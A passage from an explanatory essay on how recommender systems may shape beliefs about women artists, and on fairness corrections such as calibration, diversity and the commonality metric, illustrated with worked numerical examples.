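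If that reading is right, ordinary media can strengthen a norm without promoting it, even against people's wishes. This is close to the harm critics fear from recommenders. But the social pressure is only inferred from which women changed. Also, giving a woman a radio adds a new medium to her life, while a recommender usually changes what people choose within a medium they already use.

A personalised list also resembles the Mexican CD more than the loudspeaker, because each user sees her own list and doesn't know what is on anyone else's. If the Mexican result carries over, a skew in private recommendations should affect norms less than an equally large skew on national radio, and a correction should have less effect too. If a service added women to every listener's recommendations, listeners might not realise that others were also hearing more women unless the interface showed it.

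Recommendations aren't completely private, however. Friends talk about them, and many services display play counts and charts. People also tend to overestimate how many others share their beliefs, so a user might assume that her own recommendations reflect everybody's taste. A skew in them could then shape her idea of the norm without any common knowledge, though none of these experiments tested that possibility.

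### How small shifts add up, and when they don't

The effect that Kay and colleagues found would be hard to notice in any one person, but it could matter across a population. Suppose ten million listeners estimate what share of guitarists are women, and their estimates follow a bell curve with an average of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 points. Then suppose women make up 20% of the guitarists recommended to them instead of 40%. If Kay and colleagues' coefficient of 0.07 applied, each listener's estimate would fall by 0.07 × 20, or 1.4 points.

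| Estimate of women's share | Listeners before | Listeners after | Additional people | Proportional increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 557,000 | 11% |
| Below 30% | 15.9% | 19.5% | 362,000 | 23% |
| Below 20% | 2.3% | 3.1% | 87,000 | 38% |

The shift adds the most people near the middle of the curve, but it has the largest proportional effect at the extreme. This matters if people act only when a belief passes some threshold. If parents who put the figure below 20% steer their daughters towards another instrument, a shift of 1.4 points could affect tens of thousands of families, none of which could trace its decision to a recommender.

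The calculation assumes that everyone's estimate moves in the same direction. If the lists instead raised the estimates of a random half of listeners by 1.4 points and lowered those of the other half by the same amount, the effects would nearly cancel out. The share below 40% would stay at 50%, and the share below 20% would rise only from 2.3% to 2.4%.

But personalised lists aren't assigned at random. In Ekstrand and Kluver's tests, people who had read few books by women were generally recommended few. Suppose the lists lower the estimates of listeners who are already below the average and raise the rest, so that the average stays at 40%. The share below 20% still rises to 3.1%, as it did when everyone's estimate fell. The average can therefore stay the same while a growing minority thinks of the guitar as a man's instrument.

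Whether the shift grows over time depends on how much of it lasts. Suppose listeners see such lists every month and each time move 7% of the way from their current estimate towards the share in the lists. Between months, a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives. It then settles at:

final shift = 1.4 / (1 − 0.93*r*)

If none of the shift fades, estimates fall by 11.6 points in a year and eventually by the full 20. If half of it fades each month, the shift never exceeds 2.6 points. If all of it fades between exposures, the shift is 1.4 points after each exposure, no matter how long the lists continue. The shift could fade because people forget the lists, or because they see women play guitar at concerts, at school and among friends.

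The long-run effect therefore depends heavily on *r*, which the image experiments don't provide. Kay and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after exposure. Their suggestion that continued exposure might shift perceptions over time relies on cultivation theory, an idea from television research that repeated portrayals shape viewers' beliefs about the world. Vlasceanu and Amodio also only suggest that repeated exposure may have a cumulative effect.

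A short experiment could also underestimate the effect of years of exposure. If people have used a skewed service for a decade, their beliefs may already reflect it when the experiment begins, so one more page of results may change them little. A test of long-term effects would need to vary people's ordinary recommendations for months or years, then check their beliefs again after the recommendations stopped differing. None of the experiments described here did this.

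Even a lasting change in belief may not affect what people do. The hiring decisions in the image experiments were hypothetical, and a real employer would know much more about each applicant than a photograph shows. The broadcast experiments give stronger evidence about behaviour because they include real actions, such as signing a petition or using contraception. They also suggest that behaviour can change while personal beliefs barely change. A survey showing no change in listeners' own views of women musicians would therefore not rule out harm, because promoters and audiences might still act on what they think everyone else believes.

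## Why corrections made user by user can leave the pattern in place

If skewed lists can shift beliefs and norms, correcting the lists should help, and engineers already have several ways to do this. In most of them, engineers judge each list by how well it fits the person who receives it, such as how accurately it predicts her choices or how closely it matches her past listening. Every list on a service can pass such a test while women artists get only a fifth of the exposure and most listeners never hear them.

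### Equal accuracy for different groups of users

User-side fairness means that similar users, or different groups of users, get similarly good recommendations. *Not Just Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Beattie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a child who searches for "Sven movie". The child probably wants *Frozen*, but a search engine trained mainly on data from adults may treat "sven" as "seven" and return the violent thriller *Se7en*.

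Engineers can look for such problems by comparing accuracy between groups. A common measure is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which uses the same position weights as the earlier exposure calculations. Suppose a listener is known to like two songs, and her list puts them first and third. Their weights add up to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best possible list, with the two songs first and second, would score 1.63, so her NDCG is 1.5/1.63, or 0.92. The unfairness between two groups of users is then:

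gap = difference between the groups' average NDCG

*Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that trains a system to reduce this gap. The method could help users like the women in Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, whose profiles drifted towards the taste of a mostly male population.

Closing the gap in accuracy between groups of users doesn't necessarily change whose music they hear. Suppose men and women on a service both play songs by women 20% of the time, and the system recommends only songs by men. It misses a fifth of each group's listening, so it can be equally accurate for both. Engineers can also close a gap by making the better-served group's recommendations worse.

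Much research on fairness still focuses on users. Howorka (2024), in *Investigating Fairness in Recommender Systems*, reviewed 24 papers and found that they generally defined fairness as equal treatment of groups of users, though the sample is small. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, write that research has evaluated "almost exclusively" the end user's experience. An NDCG gap leaves out the other people they list as having a stake in a music service, including songwriters, labels and concert venue owners. It also leaves out the third parties they also count, who never use the service but are affected by it. These would include members of the public whose idea of music changes.

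### Calibration to the user's own history

Calibration means matching the mix of items in a user's recommendations to the mix in that user's history. *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of 53 papers by Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), traces the term to a 2018 paper by Harald Steck. In Steck's example, someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get about 70% romance and 30% action. A system designed only for accuracy might recommend only romances, because this user is more likely to watch a romance than an action film.

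The usual measure of a mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each category, let *p* be its share of the user's history and *q* its share of the list. Then:

miscalibration = sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all categories

The result is 0 when the two mixes are identical. The formula doesn't work if a category is missing from the list, so engineers commonly blend 1% of the user's historical mix into *q*. The table applies the formula to a listener whose history is 20% songs by women.

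| Songs by women in a list of ten | Miscalibration |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 3.36 |

A second program, a re-ranker, then chooses from the system's best candidates, typically the top 100. It builds the list one item at a time, each time adding the item that gives the list the highest score:

score = (1 − λ) × predicted relevance − λ × miscalibration

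The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores calibration, to 1, which ignores relevance. If none of the 100 candidates is by a woman, no value of λ can put a woman's work in the list.

Calibration removes any skew that the system adds. In the MovieLens example, calibrating each list by the director's gender would raise the exposure of films by women from 5% to about 7%, which is their share of past interactions. In the earlier feedback formula, perfect calibration sets the shortfall *b* to zero, so the loop has no shortfall to magnify.

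But calibration uses the skew in past listening as its target. For the listener in the table, a list with equal numbers of women and men scores more than four times as badly as a list with one woman. If earlier recommendations have changed her taste, calibration preserves that change.

Most studies calibrate recommendations by genre, not by the creator's gender, which can preserve a gender skew less visibly. Since men perform nearly all the rap on Spotify, a list that gives a rap fan the right amount of rap will contain very few women, however it is re-ranked. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach similarly warn that calibration on job platforms may reduce an existing bias or inadvertently maintain it.

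One proposal in the survey combines the user's history with a target that experts set for the whole system. If the experts chose 50% women and the two had equal weight, the target for a user whose history is 20% women would be 35%. The re-ranking would work the same way, but it would now change the pattern, and someone would have to justify the 50% target.

### Bias defined as a mismatch with the user

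The idea that a fair list is one that matches the user is still current. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, an April 2026 paper mostly by researchers at Amazon Music, notes that popularity bias can refer to how popular a system's recommendations are overall, how heavily they concentrate on a few items, or how far they depart from what each user has consumed before. The paper uses the last meaning.

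To measure the mismatch, the paper finds the median popularity of a user's recommendations and checks what share of the user's history is less popular than that. The share should be half. If it is 70%, the recommendations are too mainstream for this user, and if it is 30%, they are too obscure. The paper repeats the comparison at other points of the distribution and averages the squared errors. A method called SPREE then adjusts the model's internal calculations for each user, so that people with obscure tastes get fewer popular items and people with mainstream tastes get more.

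On four datasets (places visited in Tokyo, beer ratings and two sets of film ratings), SPREE reduced the mismatch by 4% to 16%. The overall popularity of the recommendations, measured on a logarithmic scale, stayed the same on the two film datasets and rose by 1% and 4% on the others. The paper describes this as effectively a "zero-sum adjustment", because SPREE moves popular items from some users to others.

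The paper also reports a test that pushed every user away from popular items. This reduced the overall popularity of the recommended items by 22% on the Tokyo data and by 7% on the smaller film dataset, but it more than doubled the mismatch on both, so the system became much more biased by the paper's definition.

The paper's introduction says that popularity bias harms women artists and marginalises minority cultures. It also argues that correcting the mismatch in popularity between users' histories and their recommendations would benefit creators as a side effect, and that platforms are more likely to act because they care about users' experience. The commercial argument is plausible, but the results don't show the side effect. On three of the four datasets, the uncorrected system already recommended items that were somewhat less popular than those in the average user's history, so a closer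 match would not favour obscure creators overall. SPREE is a reasonable way to help a jazz fan who keeps getting chart pop, but that is a different problem from the harm to women artists and minority cultures.

### Variety within a list

Another common correction increases the variety in each list. A standard measure is the average difference between pairs of items:

diversity = pairs that differ / all pairs

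A list of ten songs has 45 pairs. If each song comes from a different genre, all 45 pairs differ in genre and the list gets the maximum score of 1. Varying the genres keeps lists from being monotonous and gives small genres a place in lists that would otherwise omit them, but a list can get the maximum score even if men recorded all ten songs.

Measuring variety by the artist's gender would help more. A list with two women and eight men has 16 mixed pairs and scores 0.36. An equal list has 25 and scores 0.56, the maximum. Unlike calibration, this measure pulls lists towards equal numbers even if the user has mostly played men. But a list with eight women and two men also scores 0.36, so the measure would reduce women's share wherever they were in the majority.

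Making each user's list more varied also does not necessarily make the lists differ from one another. A service could send the same ten songs, from ten genres, to a million people. Every list would be as diverse as possible, but the service would be recommending only ten songs in total. A milder version of this happened in the simulated shops described earlier.

A recommender may increase the variety of what a person consumes without introducing her to anything new. In the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, the SpectralCF recommender spread Last.fm users' plays more evenly, but mostly among artists they already knew. ItemKNN, by contrast, brought new listeners to niche artists, so the result depends on the recommender.

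Ferraro and colleagues point out that teams regularly have to justify diversity by its effect on measures such as user retention, so services may also abandon variety if it doesn't improve those measures. A change that slightly bored each listener but widened what the public heard would fail that test.

### Letting users choose

A service could instead let listeners adjust their own recommendations, for example with a setting for more music by women or from other countries. This is ethically attractive because nobody changes a person's list without her consent.

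There is little evidence on how such controls affect a population. In one simulation, by Buhayh and others, users could switch between a general recommender and one devoted to a single niche genre. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) reports that both fans and suppliers of niche items benefited. The simulated users chose by how useful they found each recommender's suggestions, so they already had a reason to switch.

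The effect on everyone else depends on how many people use the setting. Suppose women make up 20% of every listener's recommendations, and the setting doubles that. If 5% of listeners turn it on, women's overall share rises to 21%. Half of all listeners would have to turn it on for the share to reach 30%. The listeners who turn it on are probably people who already care about hearing more women, while those who hear none have the least reason to look for it.

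Like the Italian listeners mentioned earlier, people may also not notice that anything needs changing. In a study of 500 people described by Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, Alves and others adjusted film recommendations to include more low-budget films and fewer blockbusters. The change affected what people chose without making the recommendations seem worse, but people reported noticing that the list was fairer only when they were given an explanation of this. Controls therefore mainly suit users who are already dissatisfied with their lists.

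### The same average from very different lists

Provider fairness means distributing exposure fairly among the people who make the recommended items. Some methods enforce it within each list, as FA\*IR does with its target for the share of women, while others enforce it across all lists together. *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization* (2024) describes one method that regulates exposure by the continent where a film or book was produced, and another that limits how many times a system can recommend an item across all users.

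Methods of this second kind already measure a population, which is one reason the claim by Ferraro and colleagues about individual users needs the word "mainly". Fernando Diaz, who co-wrote their paper, had also co-written the 2022 paper by Wu, Mitra and colleagues, which defines measures of exposure to all users. The commonality paper makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend: fairness metrics deal with the exposure of individual providers or with how well a system serves users, and so miss the combined effect on what a population likes and knows about.

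A population average doesn't show how exposure is distributed among users. Suppose a service gives each of its 100 users a list of ten songs, and every place on a list gets equal attention. Under both System A and System B, songs by women fill 200 of the 1,000 places. In System A, 20 users get only songs by women, and the other 80 get none. In System B, every user gets two of them.

Women's share of exposure is 20% in both systems. If 20% is also the target, a measure of total exposure finds both perfectly fair. To tell them apart, an auditor has to calculate the error for each user before averaging. A simplified version of two measures from Wu, Mitra and colleagues shows the difference:

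population error = (women's share of all exposure − target)²

individual error = average over users of (women's share of the user's list − target)²

In System A, the individual error is 0.8² for 20 users and 0.2² for the other 80, which averages 0.16. The table also gives the miscalibration of each system under two assumptions about what users have played before.

| Measure | System A: 20 users get only women | System B: everyone gets two women |
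|---|---|---|
| Women's share of exposure | 20% | 20% |
| Population error | 0 | 0 |
| Individual error | 0.16 | 0 |
| Users who get any songs by women | 20 | 100 |
| Miscalibration, if 20 users have played only women and 80 only men | 0 | 0.49 |
| Miscalibration, if everyone has played 20% women | 1.27 | 0 |

If the audience was already divided, System A is perfectly calibrated as well as fair on average. A calibration re-ranker would turn System B into System A, and 80 of the 100 users would keep hearing only men. A service could truthfully report that it had matched every user's taste and recommended women in proportion to their share of past listening.

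System A may be better for some artists and listeners. Women get the same number of placements in both systems, but 20 devoted listeners may buy more concert tickets than 100 people who each hear two songs. The 20 fans might also resent a list with eight songs by men. System B is better suited to changing what the public as a whole associates with music, because everyone hears some women. System A may therefore be as good as System B in allocative terms, or better, but the two differ in the risk of representational harm.

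The individual error would detect the problem only if the target is 20% for every user. In the framework of Wu, Mitra and colleagues, the target can come from an ideal system that gives equal exposure to equally relevant items. A service that infers relevance from past listening may rate songs by women as irrelevant to someone who has played only men. The ideal list for that person would then contain no songs by women, and the individual error in System A would fall to zero.

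The paper also measures exposure to groups of users, which would show whether a service recommends Black-owned businesses mainly to Black job seekers and white-owned ones mainly to white job seekers. This measure would reveal a problem in System A if the 20 fans were women and the other 80 users were men. If men and women were equally likely to be fans, each group would receive 20% on average and the measure would show no problem.

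Wu, Mitra and colleagues tested their fairness measures on MovieLens, grouping users by age and gender and films by genre. A system's score for how well it distributed individual films to individual users was generally a poor predictor of its scores on the other measures. A team that optimises one kind of fairness therefore can't assume it has achieved the others.

### When corrections to individual lists add up

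Defenders of user-level correction can reply that women's overall share of exposure is the average of their shares in individual lists. If a rule raises women's share from 20% to 30% in every list, their share across the population also rises to 30%, and every listener hears more music by women.

This is correct, so acting on one list at a time isn't in itself the problem. A simple rule that puts two songs by women in every list could produce System B. Calibration doesn't change the overall pattern because it bases each list's target on that user's past, so repeating the correction across users reproduces the past. SPREE doesn't reduce the overall popularity of recommendations because its changes for different users largely cancel out.

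A target that doesn't depend on past listening behaves differently. Suppose a service aims to give women a share *T* of every list, and listeners play the added songs as readily as the ones they replace. With the adoption rate η and original taste *s*₀ from the earlier formula, women's share of listening becomes:

share = η*T* + (1 − η)*s*₀

If *T* is 40% and *s*₀ is 25%, women's share rises to 37% when 80% of choices follow recommendations, and to 32.5% when half do. The rise lasts as long as the service keeps the rule. If the service later returns to reproducing past listening, the share drifts back to 25%, unless listeners have come to seek out more music by women themselves.

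### Whether the gains survive retraining

The formula assumes that the correction keeps working as the system retrains on its own results, and few studies test this. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies of popularity bias used only stored data and never updated the model. They also screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a correction with retraining, either in simulation or on live users. Of these 24, 13 measured only performance, such as clicks. Ten of the 24 included a live test, and only three of those measured fairness.

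In one of the broadest recent tests, Holzleitner and colleagues simulated about 50 rounds of recommendation with eight personalised algorithms on four datasets. In each round, every user picked one item at random from a list of 30, and the system retrained. They compared the uncorrected algorithms with two kinds of re-ranking. One calibrates recommendations to the popularity of each user's past choices, and the other, xQuAD, makes more room for less popular items.

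On the larger of two MovieLens datasets, both corrections kept the recommended items less popular throughout the simulation, but the effect was noticeable only at high settings, 0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A service that chose a low setting to protect accuracy might see very little effect. xQuAD often did more than calibration to bring less popular items into the lists, which is unsurprising because it doesn't try to match the user's history.

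The corrections were much weaker on data from Epinions, a product-review site. With BPR, a common collaborative filter, fairness to less popular items could decline over time, and strong corrections sometimes helped little. On average, Epinions users had rated about 0.4% of the products, while MovieLens users had rated 3.4% of the films. Data from a streaming catalogue with millions of songs is sparser still, so the Epinions result may be the better guide to music. The corrections had similar effects on popularity in Amazon's music data.

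These results also depend on simulated users who, unlike many real listeners, chose only from recommendations and were as likely to pick a promoted item as any other. The study measured fairness to unpopular items, not to women or non-Western artists, whose position could improve or worsen as hits lost exposure. The earlier simulations of moving male artists down the list are more relevant, and women's gains lasted in those simulations.

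In their survey, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found only one live test of calibration, by Klimashevskaia and others. It promoted less popular items without reducing how often users clicked on recommendations, which is an encouraging sign that calibration may not make recommendations worse for users. However, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach warn that such tests often run for only a few weeks, which makes long-term effects hard to predict.

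A correction can also last without closing the gap between groups. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2022 simulation, led by Nil-Jana Akpinar, of a system like the one that suggests new contacts on LinkedIn. Fairness corrections improved the overall results, but the minority group remained at a disadvantage in the long run. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* explains how such a gap can sustain itself. A group that gets more exposure becomes more active, which brings it more exposure, while the other group gradually withdraws. A musician who has already stopped releasing songs won't benefit much if a service later starts ranking her songs fairly.

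The paper suggests treating fairness as a long-term goal, with a fast process that ranks individual lists and a slow one that sets the exposure target. The slow process could raise the target if women's share of listening did not grow. But if it tracked only their total share, it could reach its goal with System A and leave 80 of the 100 users as they were, so it would also need to track how many users hear any women.

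## Measuring whether everyone meets neglected content: the commonality metric

Counting the users who hear any women is the simplest way to track how many do, but it treats a listener who gets one song by a woman the same as one who gets fifty. Commonality measures how far every user at once becomes familiar with chosen categories of content. Ferraro and colleagues designed it so that high exposure for some users can't easily make up for no exposure for others, as it can when exposure is averaged in System A.

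### Why every user counts

The metric draws on the principles of public service media, which are publicly accountable broadcasters and platforms with a public remit, such as the BBC and its Canadian and Australian counterparts. They are independent of government in principle, though that independence can be fragile. Ferraro and colleagues take three principles from the scholarship on these media and apply them to recommenders in general, without aiming to reform the broadcasters themselves.

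Universality means addressing everyone and giving them some shared cultural experience, while diversity means offering work from many genres and many kinds of creator. Both serve cultural citizenship. The sociologist T. H. Marshall divided citizenship into civil, political and social elements, and later theorists added a cultural one. In their view, citizens also have a right to be visible in their society's culture, to be represented with dignity, and to keep a distinct identity and pass it on.

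A service can be universal without being diverse, as when it plays everyone the same chart hits. The reverse happens when it gives each minority a channel that nobody else watches. Georgina Born argued in 2006 that pluralist societies need both universality and diversity, because their groups have to recognise one another and share some experiences.

The cultural theorist Stuart Hall gave a reason for combining the two when he argued in 1993 that the quality of life of Black people and ethnic minorities depends on "the whole society knowing more about the 'black experience'". The people who affect a Black woman's life include employers, teachers and neighbours who may never choose to watch a film by a Black director. A recommender that offers such films only to existing fans could give the film-makers plenty of exposure without reaching these people.

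Ferraro and colleagues add an argument from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum that music, film and literature build empathy by engaging people's emotions. This is partly an empirical claim, and the metric relies on it without testing it. A high score would show that a service had put a category of work in front of a population, but not that anyone thought or acted differently afterwards.

### How much of a category one user meets

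Editors who answer to people knowledgeable about a field choose categories, such as films by women or music from West Africa, and decide which works belong in them. The next step is to estimate how much of each category a user will encounter in a list of recommendations.

Users rarely read to the end, so the metric includes a simple model of browsing. A user starts at the top and, after each item, either carries on with probability γ, known as patience, or stops. The chance of stopping at exactly place *k* is:

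(1 − γ) × γᵏ⁻¹

With a patience of 0.9, everyone sees the first item, 66% of users reach the fifth and 39% reach the tenth. Users see ten items on average.

Familiarity is the expected fraction of a category's items that a user meets while reading down the list:

familiarity = sum over all places *k* of (chance of stopping at *k*) × (fraction of the category in the first *k* places)

For a long list, a quicker way to get the same answer is to add up the user's chances of reaching each of the category's items and divide by the number of items in the category. Suppose a category contains 20 films, and a list has one of them in first place and another in tenth. The user is certain to reach the first and has a 39% chance of reaching the tenth, so familiarity is 1.39/20, or 0.07. If the tenth-place film moves up to second, familiarity rises to 1.9/20, or 0.095.

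Large categories score low whatever the service does. For a category of 20 films, a list that opened with all of them would give a familiarity of 0.44. For a category of 500 films by women, no list could score above 0.02, because the average user sees only ten items. Yet a user who has been shown ten films by women has learned a fair amount about them, however many more are in the catalogue. The score is therefore useful for comparing two systems on the same category, but not for comparing users' knowledge of two categories.

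Ferraro and colleagues argue that familiarity measures how comprehensively users meet a category, whereas fairness and diversity metrics measure only its presence. This difference disappears in comparisons between systems, because the category has the same number of items for every system, and dividing by that number can't change which system scores higher. The comparison depends only on how much attention the category gets in each list. The metric also assumes that each user reads only one list. Over many lists, comprehensiveness would matter, because a tenth play of the same Nigerian song would add nothing to the fraction of the category a listener had met.

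### From one user to everyone

Commonality for a category is the product of all the users' familiarities:

commonality = familiarity of user 1 × familiarity of user 2 × … × familiarity of user *m*

Ferraro and colleagues treat each user's familiarity score as the probability that the user becomes familiar with the category. The product of these scores is then the probability that every user does. The table compares three systems, each with three users.

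| System | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Average familiarity | Commonality | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.45 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The average is 0.5 in all three systems. Commonality is zero for System P, because Cleo meets nothing from the category, and highest for System R, which treats everyone alike.

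The product responds to proportional changes. Doubling one user's familiarity doubles the score, whether familiarity rises from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.4 to 0.8. Doubling it takes one more film by a woman for a user who would otherwise come across one, but ten more for a user who would come across ten. A service can therefore raise its score with the fewest added films by recommending them to the users who currently come across the fewest.

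In a real population, the product is too small for a computer to store in the usual way. If each of the 6,040 MovieLens users had a familiarity of 0.1, commonality would be 10⁻⁶⁰⁴⁰. Engineers can add the logarithms of the familiarities instead, which ranks systems in the same order. The geometric mean, the *m*th root of the product for *m* users, also keeps the order and is easier to interpret. By the geometric mean, System Q is as good as one that gave all three users a familiarity of 0.45.

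### Combining several categories

A service that promotes several categories has to combine their scores. In the first version of the metric, Ferraro and colleagues averaged the scores over categories, and they warned that a single category could dominate the average. If each of 6,040 users had a familiarity of 0.1 with one category and 0.05 with another, the first category's score would be about 10¹⁸¹⁸ times as large as the second's, so the second category would have almost no effect on the average.

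The longer version uses Borda ranking, a method best known from elections. Within each category, the system with the highest commonality gets 1 point, the next gets 2, and so on. The system with the fewest total points wins. The result therefore depends on which systems are compared, but not directly on the size of each category.

In the example below, System X initially beats System Y. The team then adds Systems V and W, which come between Y and X on South Asian films and below both on everything else.

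| Category | X against Y only | Y against X only | X with V and W added | Y with V and W added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films by women | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| West African films | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| South Asian films | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total points | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

System Y now wins, although X and Y recommend what they did before. Borda ranking also ignores how large the differences are and gives a winner even when every system leaves most users with nothing. It can help a team choose between candidates but can't establish whether a service is good enough. The geometric mean for each category would be more useful for that.

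### Tests on films, music and books

Ferraro and colleagues tested the metric on three existing datasets and chose the categories themselves instead of having editors do it. The film data were MovieLens ratings. The music data covered 18,711 Last.fm users and 28,341 items, of which 2,712 belonged to at least one chosen category. The book data came from LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their own books, and covered 7,279 users and 37,232 books, of which 8,171 belonged to a category.

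The categories included women creators in all three media, non-binary musicians, independent films and books, and a range of regions outside the West. None of the film or music categories identified creators by race, though the books had a category called "Multicultural & Race". The film and music categories both included African regions, but a film by a Black British or Black American man would count only if it fitted another category, such as independent film. The tests therefore cover little of the experience Hall wrote about.

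The researchers mainly wanted to know whether commonality ranks recommenders differently from existing metrics. They used Kendall's τ, which checks whether two metrics agree on which system is better in every pair. It is 1 if the metrics agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half.

| Metric compared with commonality | Films | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
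| NDCG (accuracy) | −0.205 | 0.450 | 0.072 |
| α-NDCG (accuracy, with credit for covering several categories) | −0.062 | 0.512 | 0.254 |
| Disparate exposure (fairness) | 0.721 | 0.326 | 0.763 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal exposure (fairness) | 0.616 | 0.698 | 0.062 |
| Absolute difference in exposure (fairness) | 0.339 | 0.605 | −0.647 |
| EPD (distance from the user's past choices) | 0.702 | 0.822 | 0.763 |
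| EILD (variety within a list) | 0.730 | 0.853 | 0.782 |

No accuracy or fairness metric matches commonality consistently. In the first version of their paper, Ferraro and colleagues found a correlation of −0.448 between commonality and NDCG, an accuracy metric, on the film data, and inferred that choosing more accurate systems would sacrifice commonality. In the longer version, they found a weaker correlation of −0.205 using the same ratings and categories, most likely because they switched from averaging to Borda ranking. In music, the more accurate systems generally had higher commonality. They still conclude in the longer version that highly accurate algorithms do badly on commonality, but their correlations don't support this as a general rule.

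The music figures are imprecise because they come from only 12 systems. These were five models, each trained in two ways, plus a popularity list and a random order.

The researchers also tested commonality after removing category labels from some items. It ranked the systems in nearly the same order, and its rankings changed less than those of most of the fairness and diversity metrics. They explain that incomplete labels affect all systems alike, but real gaps may affect some systems more than others. If obscure African music is the most likely to lack labels, a system that recommended more of it could get less credit than it deserved.

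Commonality was also robust when the researchers calculated it from a sample of users. But a small sample will often miss rare failures. If one user in 10,000 encounters nothing from a category, a random sample of 600 has only about a 6% chance of including such a user.

### What the match with diversity metrics means

The figures for EILD and EPD contradict the introduction to the longer paper, which states that commonality is not correlated with existing metrics. EILD, or expected intra-list distance, is a version of the variety measure described earlier that gives more weight to items near the top of the list. EILD and commonality agreed on roughly 87% to 93% of pairs of systems, so a team that had used EILD to choose among these recommenders would usually have made the same choice with commonality.

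Later in the paper, Ferraro and colleagues acknowledge the high correlation and offer an explanation. EILD and EPD depend on how much promoted content users see on average, while commonality depends on whether all of them see it. Two systems can therefore have the same average variety but different commonality. Suppose each of 100 users gets ten songs, two by women and eight by men. By the earlier formula, each list has a variety of 16/45, or about 0.36. In a second system, 64 users get five songs by women and five by men, which scores 25/45, and the other 36 get only songs by men, which scores 0. The average is again 16/45, but commonality is above zero in the first system and zero in the second.

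The metric can therefore detect something new, but the tests don't show that it makes much difference in practice. They compared ordinary recommenders, and no comparison was between two systems with equal average variety. Random order may also have inflated the correlation, since it tends to produce varied lists and spreads every category across all users. In the music test, one-sixth of all pairs involved the random system.

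In *Pessimistic Evaluation*, Diaz (2024) describes convergent validity, which means that a measure should agree with others of the same thing, and discriminant validity, which means that it should not agree with measures of different things. Diaz also notes that a perfect correlation would make a new measure unnecessary. By these tests, the correlation with EILD is too high if variety within a list and shared familiarity are different values. If they are nearly the same value, the case for a second metric is weaker.

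Multiplying across users isn't entirely new. Ferraro and colleagues show that the fairness metric based on Kullback–Leibler divergence also ranks systems by a product over users. That metric multiplies each category's relative exposure in a user's list, and its ranking of the book recommenders was almost unrelated to commonality's.

### When one user can sink the score

Ferraro and colleagues describe their approach as "very conservative", because a single user with a low probability of exposure pulls the score down. If one user out of a million has a familiarity of zero, the whole product is zero, so a system that reached the other 999,999 would score the same as one that reached nobody. The unreached user might be a parent who only uses the app to play white noise for a baby.

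The usual repair for a geometric mean, as Diaz describes it, is to replace any value below 0.00001 with 0.00001. This makes the metric much more lenient, because otherwise a single user at zero would bring the whole metric to zero. With the repair, if 1,000 users all have a familiarity of 0.5 and one drops to zero, the other 999 need to rise only to about 0.505 to make up for her. How strictly the metric requires reaching "every user" therefore depends largely on this technical choice.

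Diaz, who also helped to design commonality, shows that a geometric mean can even give a higher score to the system with the worse-off user. Scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 rank above three scores of 0.25, since the products are 0.09 and 0.016. A rule called leximin reverses this ranking, because it compares the worst-served user in each system and moves on to the next worst only if there is a tie. Comparing only the worst-served users is often useless, because most systems fail someone completely. In one search competition, 83% of the entries tied on that basis.

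In Diaz's tests on film, beer and book recommenders, leximin and the geometric mean ranked systems similarly, with correlations of 0.75, 0.86 and 0.95. The tests measured accuracy, not familiarity, but they suggest the choice between the two rules may matter less for ordinary recommenders than in constructed examples.

Both rules are stricter than Hall's argument requires. The lives of people in a minority don't depend on everyone knowing about its culture, and would hardly change if one listener in a thousand never heard a Black musician. An alternative is to measure the share of users who meet at least, say, three works from a category. This would be cruder than commonality, but it would fit the argument well and be easier to explain to the public, although someone would still have to justify the choice of three.

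### Users who influence each other or start with different knowledge

Only if users are independent does multiplying their probabilities give the chance that everyone becomes familiar with the content. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a 50% chance of watching a Senegalese film. If they decide separately, the chance that both see it is 25%. If they always watch films together, it is 50%. Commonality would be 0.25 in both cases, so it understates shared experience among people who watch together or pass on recommendations, who are also the most likely to talk about what they have seen.

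The metric also assumes that everyone starts with the same background in each category. The same list of films gets the same score whether it is shown to a woman who grew up on Nigerian cinema or a man who has never seen a Nigerian film. If the service stops recommending Nigerian films to the woman because she has seen them all, its score falls, even though she already knows them well. Ferraro and colleagues leave differences in background to future work. They suggest that showing people such work again may still promote a common experience, at the risk of giving fans too much of it.

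A metric that accounted for past experience would direct promotion towards people who know least about a category. That would fit Hall's argument better, but the service would need to know what people have read, watched and heard elsewhere.

### The same works or the same kind of work

Commonality measures shared familiarity with a category, not particular works, so two users who each meet two works from the category can score the same whether or not those works are the same. The table shows examples in which two users each read a list of four songs to the end and ten songs in the catalogue belong to the neglected category. Overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of songs that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. Barlacchi and colleagues used the same index to compare what simulated users had consumed.

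| What the two users get | Average familiarity | Commonality | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same four songs, two of them neglected | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Entirely different songs, two of them neglected in each list | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
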